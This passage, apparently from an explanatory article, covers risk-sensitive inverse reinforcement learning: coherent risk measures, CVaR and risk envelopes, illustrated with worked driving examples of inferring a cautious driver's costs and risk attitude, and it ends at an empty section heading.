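# Inferring costs and risk attitudes from cautious demonstrations: risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning with coherent risk measures

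## Inverse reinforcement learning and measures of risk

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do. Engineers have used it to imitate human drivers, predict where pedestrians will walk and control legged robots. To connect wants to actions, IRL methods usually assume that people choose the action with the lowest average cost. This assumption fits badly when a rare disaster is possible. Risk-sensitive IRL tries to fix this by estimating people's attitudes to risk along with what they want.

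A driver following a car that speeds up and brakes without warning might keep a gap of sixty metres where most people would keep thirty. She may dislike collisions more than other drivers do, or she may dislike them equally but give an unlikely collision more weight than its probability warrants. Suppose the long gap carries a penalty of 1, for lost time and other cars cutting in, and the short gap carries no penalty except a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision. If she assigns a collision a penalty of 150 and judges by averages, the short gap has an expected penalty of 1.5, so she keeps the long one. If she assigns a collision a penalty of 50 but treats the one chance in a hundred as three, the short gap again comes to 1.5. She keeps the sixty-metre gap in both cases, so an observer can't tell from that choice alone which explanation is right.

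The two explanations predict different behaviour in an emergency. Suppose a collision is certain unless she steers onto the verge, at a cost of 100. She steers off if she rates a collision at 150, but accepts the collision if she rates it at 50, because the probability of a certain event can't be inflated. A learner (the algorithm or robot that infers from her behaviour) could therefore predict her perfectly on ordinary days and still be wrong in an emergency. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues built a driving game around an erratic leader of this kind in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). They describe their work as the first to infer costs and a general, axiomatically justified attitude to risk together.

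### From behaviour to costs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines it in the standard way, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, a starting state, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. For the driver, the state consists of positions and speeds, an action is a setting of the wheel and pedals, and the uncertainty is in what the leader does next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far.

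The costs of following a policy from the start add up to a total, $Z$. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and papers in this field use both.) $Z$ is a random variable because the leader's behaviour varies from run to run. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known cost function and searches for the policy with the smallest expected total. In IRL, the learner starts from demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from a person or simulated expert (the demonstrator), and searches for a cost function under which those actions would have been sensible.

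Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, argue for inferring costs rather than copying actions because preferences carry over to new situations better than habits do. A cost function still ranks the options in states the demonstrator never visited, where a copied policy is of little help.

A search over all possible cost functions would be hopeless, so the learner usually assumes a weighted sum of features:

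$$C(x,u) = c_1\phi_1(x,u) + c_2\phi_2(x,u) + \dots + c_H\phi_H(x,u),$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action. Each feature $\phi_h$ measures one thing an engineer thinks the demonstrator might care about, such as the distance to the leader or the harshness of braking, and each weight $c_h$ is how much she minds it. What remains unknown is a short list of numbers. The price is that the learner can never discover a concern for which nobody wrote a feature.

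Demonstrators are also inconsistent. The same driver in the same state won't press the pedal equally hard twice, and a learner that insisted on perfect choices might find no cost function to fit them. The common remedy is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, in which cheaper actions are more likely without being certain:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting sensibly afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the lower-cost action. If two actions have costs 1 and 2, she picks the lower-cost one half the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

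The model's other name, maximum entropy, comes from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. They looked for the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature values and is otherwise as random as possible. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The learner then chooses the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. This can be slow because the learner must solve the ordinary planning problem again for each set of weights it tries, a difficulty that Singh and colleagues attribute to maximum-entropy methods generally.

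The definition of $Q$ is risk-neutral because it uses an expected value, which is one of many ways to reduce an uncertain cost to a single number.

### Risk measures and the four axioms

A risk measure is a function $\rho$ that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number for ranking options. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) interpret $\rho(Z)$ as the deposit a certification agency would demand from a robot's owner to cover whatever the robot may do. A risk-neutral agency would demand the expected cost. An extremely cautious one would demand the largest possible cost, and they remark that a self-driving car would never leave the garage by that standard. Useful measures lie between these two extremes.

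Not every formula between the two extremes is sensible. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have them all. For any uncertain costs $Z$ and $Z'$:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. An option that never turns out worse is not riskier.
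- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$ for any fixed amount $a$. A toll of known size adds exactly its own amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two risks together are no worse than the same two assessed apart, since one may go well when the other goes badly.

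Monotonicity looks too obvious to need stating, yet a popular measure violates it. Robotics researchers often add the variance to the mean as a penalty for risk. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. One controller has costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the other has costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is at least as good everywhere and better once. Its mean plus variance is 3.75, however, against 3.4375 for its rival, so a robot using this rule would choose the controller that can only do worse. (The low cost of 1 counts against it by widening the spread.)

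The other axioms are more open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, which is reasonable when only the units change. But the axiom also covers a real tenfold increase in the stakes, and someone may feel that a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as bad. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call the property questionable in finance on similar grounds, since it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size. They work mostly with the wider class of convex risk measures, which need not have it. Subadditivity rests on the idea of spreading risks. Majumdar and Pavone admit that this idea is less clear for a humanoid robot that incurs one cost for a tilted torso and another for a wandering gaze, because it cannot run the two tasks separately. Whether people obey any of these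 axioms is an empirical question.

Two of the axioms, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, together mean that adding a constant to all costs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the agent's choices. Singh and colleagues can therefore assume, without loss of generality, that the feature weights are non-negative and sum to one.

### Value-at-risk, CVaR and spectral measures

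Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the cost exceeds the VaR in at most one case in twenty. Banks have used VaR for decades and it is easy to explain, but it does not measure how large the costs above the threshold are. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with two options. The first costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99, so VaR favours the second.

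VaR also violates subadditivity. Suppose two machines each have an independent 4% chance of failing. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each machine has a VaR of zero because its chance of failing is below 5%. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is positive.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages over the bad tail where VaR only marks its edge. At level $\alpha$ it is the mean cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

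$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_t(Z)\,dt.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the expected cost. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst-case cost. CVaR is coherent at every level, and it ranks the options correctly in the example with the ten-billion cost. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. Many finance texts quote the confidence level $1-\alpha$, so a "95% CVaR" is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

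When costs are discrete, the worst fraction $\alpha$ may end partway through an outcome. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, show that the right procedure is to split that outcome and count only the part inside the tail. With six equally likely costs and $\alpha = 5/12$, the tail holds all of the two largest costs and half of the third largest, so their weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A plain average of the outcomes at or above VaR gives a different answer, which jumps as $\alpha$ changes.

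Sarykalin and colleagues point out that CVaR estimates are less stable than VaR estimates because CVaR depends on the extreme tail, where observations are scarce, while VaR ignores the extremes. If the model of the tail is wrong, the CVaR estimate will be wrong too.

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. They are weighted averages of the cost's quantiles,

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,\mathrm{VaR}_t(Z)\,dt,$$

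where the weights $w(t)$ are non-negative, integrate to one and never increase with $t$, so a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case in which $w$ equals $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero beyond it. As Föllmer and Weber explain, the same class arises from averaging CVaRs at different levels. A person who gives half her attention to the average case and half to the worst quarter has a spectral risk measure, though no single $\alpha$ need describe her. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this class for robots. They reach it by adding two requirements to the four axioms: that only the probability distribution of costs should matter, and that two costs which always rise and fall together should earn no credit for diversification.

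### The risk envelope

A coherent risk measure has a second description, which is the one that makes inference possible. For a finite set of outcomes, the representation theorem states that $\rho$ is coherent if and only if

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

for some closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions over the outcomes. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the risk envelope. To assess a cost, go through every distribution in the envelope, compute the expected cost under each, and keep the highest.

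One direction of the theorem is easy to check. An expected cost under any fixed $q$ is monotone, shifts with a constant and scales with a multiplier, and taking a maximum preserves all three properties. Subadditivity holds because the distribution that is worst for $Z + Z'$ need not be worst for either cost alone, so the maximum of the sum cannot exceed the sum of the maxima. The converse, that every coherent measure has such an envelope, is harder to prove, and Föllmer and Weber derive it from convex duality.

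A larger envelope makes the measure more cautious. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution $p$, the measure is the expected cost. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on the outcomes, the maximum puts all its probability on the outcome with the highest cost, and the measure is the worst case. Other envelopes fall between these two. For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution $q$ that gives no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times its true probability, so $q_i \le p_i/\alpha$. The driver who treated a 1% chance as 3% was using CVaR at $\alpha = 1/3$. Godbout and Durand describe $1/\alpha$ as a budget for perturbing the probabilities, which is smallest at $\alpha = 1$ and grows as $\alpha$ falls.

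The theorem lets a learner represent an attitude to risk as a region in the space of probability distributions. Singh and colleagues aim to infer this region from demonstrations. They restrict it to a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, which can still represent CVaR and the full range of attitudes from risk-neutral to worst-case.

The envelope also covers ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Under risk in the narrow sense, the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when offered ten dollars for red, and also when offered ten dollars for black. No single estimate of the second urn's mix can justify both choices, because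 the first choice implies that it holds fewer than 50 red balls and the second implies that it holds fewer than 50 black balls.

The contradiction disappears if the chooser judges each bet by its worst expected cost over an envelope of probabilities. If missing the prize has a cost of 10, a bet on either colour from the first urn has an expected cost of 5. In the second urn, the chooser might consider any share of red between 30% and 70% possible. The worst case is then 30% red for a bet on red and 70% red for a bet on black, and both bets have an expected cost of 7. The chooser therefore consistently prefers the first urn for both colours. This is the maxmin model of choice that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, and Föllmer and Weber show how coherent risk measures fit inside it.

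Driving resembles the second urn more than the first, because nobody tells a driver the probability that the car ahead will brake. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator knows how the cars move and which disturbances can occur, but not how likely each disturbance is. This assumption is realistic, but it limits what an inferred envelope can reveal about her. A driver who knows the odds and fears bad outcomes may have the same envelope as a driver who doesn't know the odds and hedges. Both would make the same choices, so the envelope alone cannot distinguish them.

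### A worked example

Suppose following another car closely has three possible outcomes. With probability 0.7 the lead car does nothing unexpected and the cost is 0. With probability 0.2 the follower has to brake hard, at a cost of 2. With probability 0.1 the cars touch, at a cost of 10. The expected cost is $0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.4$.

Now take CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, the mean over the worst quarter of cases. The touch accounts for 0.10 of that quarter. The remaining 0.15 has to come from the hard braking, which has 0.20 available, so that outcome is split. The tail average is

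$$\frac{0.10 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 2}{0.25} = \frac{1.3}{0.25} = 5.2.$$

The envelope also gives this number. No outcome's weight may exceed $p_i/\alpha$, so the ceilings are 2.8 for good behaviour, 0.8 for hard braking and 0.4 for the touch. The expected cost is highest when the touch, the costliest outcome, has its maximum weight of 0.4 and hard braking has the remaining 0.6, which leaves zero for good behaviour. This pessimistic distribution makes the touch four times as likely as it really is, and the expected cost under it is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5.2$.

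The same procedure at other levels runs from the risk-neutral figure to the worst case:

| $\alpha$ | Weights on costs 0, 2 and 10 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 |

Suppose the driver could instead hang back at a guaranteed cost of 3, and does. If the listed costs are right and she uses CVaR, then her $\alpha$ must be below about 0.47, because at any higher level the close gap would have a CVaR below 3. But if she is risk-neutral and the listed cost of 10 for a touch is wrong, she must assign a touch a cost of more than 26. Her decision fits both readings, so a learner needs further information or assumptions to choose between them.

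### Five responses to a cautious demonstrator

The most conservative way to explain cautious demonstrations keeps ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and attributes the caution to costs alone. If a driver leaves a long gap to the car ahead, this approach infers that she strongly dislikes collisions and raises the weight on them. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the behaviour looks cautious can turn into "cost function hacking". Risk-sensitive IRL, developed by Majumdar and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues, infers a coherent risk measure together with the costs, so it allows for the possibility that she weighs probabilities pessimistically.

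Instead of a coherent risk measure, a learner can infer the demonstrator's utility function. This older tool from economics transforms costs and leaves probabilities unchanged, so a loss of 10 may count for more than ten losses of 1. In a second approach, the learner doesn't infer her risk attitude and only aims for a policy whose worst outcomes are no worse than hers. In a third, the learner itself is cautious and applies a risk measure to its own uncertainty about her costs.

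## Explaining caution by costs alone

Costs alone can explain most cautious driving, and often that explanation is right. People dislike driving two metres from the next car even when no collision occurs, so a cost function that penalized only collisions would misdescribe them whatever their attitude to risk.

### The case for risk neutrality

In the maximum-entropy model, some cost function always reproduces the caution exactly, provided that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a short proof. Suppose a noisy demonstrator takes each action $u$ in state $x$ with some probability $\pi(u \mid x)$ above zero, and set the reward (the negative cost) for that action to $\log \pi(u \mid x)$. If every future state has value zero, the model's value for the current state is the logarithm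 of the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over the actions. That sum is the total of the probabilities, which is 1, so the current state also has value zero. A value of zero in every state is therefore consistent, and the model takes each action with probability $e^{\log \pi} = \pi$. The same construction would fit the demonstrator exactly even if she chose her actions at random.

A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that she is risk-neutral, but it does mean that a risk-neutral learner with flexible enough costs can describe a cautious person in the conditions where it watched her. The same paper shows that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. The choice among them doesn't matter while the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed, because they all give the same difference in value between any two policies.

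Risk neutrality also makes planning much easier. The expected total cost of a trip is the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost of the rest, so a planner can use dynamic programming, working backwards from the end one state at a time. This always yields a best policy that doesn't depend on the past. Under other attitudes to risk, the best choice may depend on what has already happened. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe someone who must choose between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already collected 1,000 euros, and to play safe if they have collected nothing. The planner would then have to include the running total in the state, and Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the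 task. A learner that solves the planning problem again for each candidate cost function would have to handle this larger set of states every time.

Explaining caution by costs alone also leaves fewer unknowns. A learner that can adjust both the costs and the attitude to risk can change one to compensate for the other, perhaps without anyone noticing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in 2018. They showed that when a learner infers a reward function and a model of the demonstrator's behaviour from the same data, degenerate solutions are always available, even if it favours explanations that are simple overall. Fixing the behavioural model in advance stops the learner from adjusting both, but any error in that model then ends up in the inferred costs.

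Finally, the approach has been used before. Singh and colleagues, who reject the risk-neutral assumption, cite six earlier papers that applied IRL to drivers or pedestrians. They give no accuracy figures for this work, so the citations show that the methods are usable but not whether a risk-sensitive model would have done better.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some evidence against the risk-neutral approach, though from simulated experts. These were simulated robots trained to maximise a CVaR objective under random rewards, and ten of their trajectories served as demonstrations. ValueDICE, a maximum-entropy method that assumes risk neutrality, imitated them poorly, while directly copying their actions worked moderately well. The paper plausibly attributes ValueDICE's failure to the mismatch in risk attitude, but ValueDICE also differs from the paper's own method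 in other ways. A reduced version of that method, which matched only average values, gives a cleaner comparison, and it also learned the cautious behaviour badly. These results don't contradict the exact-fit proof, since a reward that fits may exist even if ten trajectories are too few to find it.

### A follower and a braking leader

A one-step example shows what a risk-neutral learner gets wrong about a driver who uses CVaR, and when the error matters. The driver is following another car and picks a gap $u$ between 0 and 10 metres. Each metre adds 1 to her cost in lost time. If the car ahead brakes, which happens with probability $p$, her cost rises by a further $k(10-u)^2/2$, where $k$ measures how much she minds being too close.

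For a risk-neutral driver the expected cost is

$$u + p\,\frac{k(10-u)^2}{2}.$$

One more metre costs 1 and saves $pk(10-u)$. She stops lengthening the gap when the two are equal, which gives

$$u = 10 - \frac{1}{pk},$$

or zero if this number is negative. With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.1$ she picks $10 - 5 = 5$ metres.

Now give the same costs to a driver who uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$. The lost time is certain, so by translation invariance it enters her assessment unchanged. Braking is the worse outcome at every gap below 10 metres, so CVaR raises its weight to the ceiling of $p/\alpha = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, as it did for the touch in the earlier example. She chooses as a risk-neutral driver would if the leader braked four times in ten:

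$$u = 10 - \frac{1}{0.4 \times 2} = 8.75.$$

A risk-neutral learner that knows $p = 0.1$ and sees a gap of 8.75 metres solves $10 - 1/(0.1k) = 8.75$ and gets $k = 8$, four times the true value. The factor is $1/\alpha$ because the learner attributes all of the demonstrator's pessimism about probabilities to a higher cost.

When $p$ is at most $\alpha$, no number of demonstrations can reveal this mistake. The driver gives braking the weight $p/\alpha$ and multiplies it by $k$, while the learner gives it the weight $p$ and multiplies it by $k/\alpha$. The products are equal, so both models predict the same gap. The predictions differ once $p$ exceeds $\alpha$. The driver's weight on braking is then 1 and can't rise further, so her gap stays at $10 - 1/2 = 9.5$ metres, but the learner's expected cost of braking keeps growing with $p$. The last two columns of the table give the cost that each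 model assigns to a gap of 5 metres.

| Probability of braking | Her gap (CVaR, $k=2$) | Predicted gap (risk-neutral, $k=8$) | Her cost for a 5 m gap | Predicted cost for a 5 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 30 | 55 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.875 | 30 | 105 |

The errors in the gap are small, at most 37.5 centimetres, because both models give a gap of nearly the full ten metres once braking is likely. The errors in the last column are larger, and they matter when she can't choose her gap freely, as in the earlier emergency. If traffic keeps her five metres behind a leader who is certain to brake, she would accept a cost of up to 30 to escape, but the learner predicts up to 105.

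Errors in the other direction can be worse. Suppose the learner watches her only when braking is certain. It sees 9.5 metres and infers $k = 2$, which is correct. It then predicts a gap of 5 metres for a road where the leader brakes one time in ten, and she keeps 8.75. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding fact for their own model, in which a utility function represents the attitude to risk: when nothing in the environment is random, the risk-sensitive agent and the risk-neutral agent have the same best policies. Demonstrations without chance can therefore show what a person minds but nothing about her caution. (This is also why a second demonstration, at a different probability, can help to separate $k$ from $\alpha$.)

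So the inferred cost predicts this driver well enough on roads like the ones where the learner watched her, but it is unreliable where the leader's habits differ. An engineer who takes $k = 8$ as her true dislike of closeness, and then builds a car that applies CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ for safety, also counts her caution twice. At $p = 0.1$ that car keeps a gap of 9.69 metres, while she would keep 8.75. The weights that researchers fit to real drivers can be misread in the same way.

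The example makes the risk-neutral learner look better than it would in general, because it has only one bad outcome. When there are several, CVaR can increase their weights by different factors. In the earlier case of a car that may brake hard or touch, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ tripled the weight on hard braking, quadrupled the weight on a touch and ignored uneventful driving. Raising a single cost can't reproduce those weights. The learner would need a separate feature for each outcome, and even then the factors would be correct only while the probabilities and ranking of the outcomes stayed the same.

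### How far a wrong model distorts the costs

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied what happens when a learner's model of how a demonstrator chooses is wrong, or "misspecified". Most of their theorems cover demonstrators of any kind, so readers have to work out from the conditions how they apply to CVaR.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that assumes one behavioural model while the demonstrator follows another. The learner infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour if its model were right. They ask when this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies, judged by expected value, as her true reward. For a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, the guarantee holds exactly when she takes every action with positive probability and her most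 likely actions are those with the best expected value. Almost any pattern of noise therefore preserves the optimal policies, but a systematic bias can change them. The CVaR driver has such a bias, since she favours a gap of 8.75 metres when the lowest expected cost is at 5 metres.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the learner is for. If it is meant to predict her gap, it has succeeded. Skalse and Abate say that they write mainly for the other purpose, finding out what a person really wants. Even for that purpose, it is arguable whether the learner has failed. If her caution is a considered attitude and not a slip, she would want a robot to keep the same 8.75-metre gap for her, so the learner has the right gap even though its explanation of her caution is wrong.

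*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that costs alone cannot capture the standard risk-averse utility functions of economics (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic). Each of these functions curves the total reward of a trajectory, so that a further loss lowers utility more when the total is already low. A step-by-step reward would have to reproduce that curve as a sum of separate terms, none of which can depend on earlier steps. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, the only transformations of the total that a new step-by-step reward can reproduce across all trajectories are straight-line ones, which leave the attitude to risk unchanged. Of their results, this one deals most directly with risk-averse agents, but it covers utility functions and not CVaR.

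Despite this result, a reward can suffice in two cases. First, some reward always makes a given policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate apply a stricter test, that the reward should rank all policies correctly, because planners in complex environments seldom find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones. Second, a reward can reproduce the curve in some environments, such as tree-shaped ones, where each state has only one possible past. But a reward built for one such environment no longer induces the same behaviour in another, much as $k = 8$ stops working when $p$ rises above $\alpha$.

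At $p = 0.1$ the CVaR driver behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver who thinks that the leader brakes with probability 0.4. For the learner, this is equivalent to having the wrong transition probabilities. The 2022 paper had already shown that, with such an error, none of the standard models guarantees recovery of exactly the right optimal policies, though it suggested that a small error would do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that, however small the error in the probabilities, no standard model can guarantee an inferred reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

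Suppose the follower's cost for one gap rises by 9 if the leader brakes and falls by 1 if the leader doesn't. At $p = 0.1$ the two changes cancel in expectation, so a learner that assumes this probability can't detect them. For a driver who acts as though $p$ were 0.4, they add $0.4 \times 9 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3$ to the expected cost, and the driver avoids that gap. If both changes are a thousand times larger, the expected cost rises by 10 even for a driver who acts as though $p$ were 0.101.

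This is a worst case, and it depends on letting costs take any form. The follower's cost function has one unknown, $k$, and changing $k$ cannot produce a pair of changes that cancel out, so the learner was wrong by only a factor of four. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, provided that the restricted set still contains the true reward. IRL with a short list of features is such a restriction, so its safety depends on the engineer's choice of features, which is hard to check. This CVaR demonstrator corresponds to a single mistaken probability, but not every CVaR demonstrator does. If braking were the worse outcome for some actions and the better one for others, her distorted probabilities would change with the action.

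Inferred costs transfer poorly even when the demonstrator is risk-neutral, which is a fair point in defence of risk neutrality. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a learner with the correct behavioural model still can't guarantee a good reward once the transition probabilities change, because of the same cancelling changes. A risk measure alone would therefore not solve the problem when costs are unrestricted. It would solve it in the follower's case, because a risk-neutral driver's $k$ carries over to every value of $p$, so all the disagreement in the table comes from the attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate add that the three standard models leave out risk aversion, and they list the extension to risk-averse people as future work. They also cite experiments in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found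 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for demonstrations gathered under several sets of transition probabilities. If a single reward close to the demonstrator's true one explains her behaviour under all of them, the learned reward transfers about as well as her own behaviour does. This condition covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task or noisier than the learner assumes, but it doesn't in general cover a driver who uses CVaR. For the follower, a risk-neutral learner needs $k = 8$ at every $p$ up to 0.25, far from the true value of 2, then $k = 4$ at $p = 0.5$ and $k = 2$ at $p = 1$.

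## Inferring the demonstrator's risk measure

A single value, $k = 2$, explains the follower's gaps at every probability of braking once the learner also infers how heavily she weighs each outcome. Majumdar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues infer her risk envelope directly, rather than assuming that she uses CVaR and fitting the level $\alpha$ to her gaps. Every coherent risk measure has an envelope, so the learner doesn't need to know which measure she uses. Earlier studies of people's attitudes to risk mostly chose a formula first and then fitted its parameters, but Singh and colleagues object that the right formula is hard to know in advance.

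### One decision with known costs

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function, and she makes one decision with a finite list of possible outcomes. Let $g(x,u)$ be the list of costs that action $u$ has in state $x$, one for each outcome. Under a distribution $q$ the expected cost is the weighted sum $g(x,u)^T q$. If her envelope is $\mathcal{P}$, she solves

$$\min_u \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; g(x,u)^T q.$$

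The expected cost is linear in $q$, so over a polytope it always reaches its maximum at a corner. Call the corners $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_N$. Her problem is then to push a ceiling $\tau$ as low as possible:

$$\min_{u,\tau} \; \tau \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau \ge g(x,u)^T v_i \;\text{ for every corner } v_i.$$

The learner sees her state $x^*$ and her action $u^*$, but it doesn't know the corners or even how many there are. It can still use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a constrained problem like this one has to satisfy. They attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each corner and require that

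$$\sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i\left(g(x^*,u^*)^T v_i - \tau^*\right) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_u\, g(x^*,u^*)^T v_i = 0,$$

where $\tau^*$ is the lowest ceiling and $\nabla_u$ is the derivative with respect to the action. By the middle condition, only a corner that touches the ceiling can have a positive multiplier. By the last one, known as stationarity, no small change of action lowers the ceiling, because any gain against one corner comes with a loss against another. (If her action is already at a limit, such as a pedal on the floor, the derivative doesn't have to be zero. It only has to show that moving back from the limit wouldn't help.)

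Mixing the corners in the proportions $\lambda_i$ gives a single distribution $\bar v$, which lies in the envelope because the envelope is convex. Under $\bar v$, the expected cost at her action is $\tau^*$ and its derivative there is zero. If costs are convex, a risk-neutral person who believed $\bar v$ would therefore choose the same action.

The learner can't compute $\bar v$ without the multipliers. What it can do is consider every distribution that makes her action stationary and take the one with the highest expected cost:

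$$\tau' = \max_{v} \; g(x^*,u^*)^T v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_u\, g(x^*,u^*)^T v = 0,$$

where $v$ ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. Since $\bar v$ is one of the candidates, $\tau'$ is at least $\tau^*$. No distribution in her envelope has an expected cost above $\tau^*$ at the action she chose, so none has one above $\tau'$. The whole envelope therefore lies in the half-space

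$$\{v : g(x^*,u^*)^T v \le \tau'\}.$$

The learner has observed $x^*$ and $u^*$, so the costs and derivatives in this problem are known numbers and only $v$ is unknown. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The true probabilities of the outcomes don't appear in it, so the learner needs only the possible outcomes and their costs. A risk-neutral learner would also need the probability that the leader brakes.

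### The cut from one gap

In the following-distance example with $k = 2$, the driver's cost is $u$ if the leader doesn't brake and $u + (10-u)^2$ if it does. Let $v$ be the weight on braking. The expected cost is $u + v(10-u)^2$, and its derivative is $1 - 2v(10-u)$. At her gap of 8.75 metres the derivative is $1 - 2.5v$, which is zero only at $v = 0.4$. The program has a single candidate, so its value is that candidate's expected cost, $8.75 + 0.4 \times 1.5625 = 9.375$. The half-space is

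$$8.75 + 1.5625\,v \le 9.375, \quad \text{or} \quad v \le 0.4.$$

With a true braking probability of 0.1, her envelope under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ contains exactly the weights from 0 to 0.4, so one demonstration has recovered the whole envelope.

The learner can infer less from a driver who tailgates at zero metres. The driver can't shorten her gap any further, so the derivative only has to be non-negative. At this gap it is $1 - 20v$, which allows any weight $v$ on braking up to 0.05. The program picks the highest, and the learner treats it as an upper bound.

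For a risk-neutral driver, the method predicts her choices correctly in this task but infers the wrong envelope. Her true envelope contains only the weight 0.1, and she keeps a gap of 5 metres. The program's value is 7.5, which gives the cut $v \le 0.1$ and leaves the learner with every weight from 0 to 0.1. Observing more gaps will not remove the lower weights, because braking is always the worse outcome in this task, so only the highest weight in the envelope affects her choice. The error would matter in a task where she gains if the leader brakes, perhaps because she wants to overtake. The worst distribution in the learner's envelope would then be the one in which the leader never brakes, and the learner would predict that she ignores a one-in-ten chance of a gain.

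### Pruning with many demonstrations

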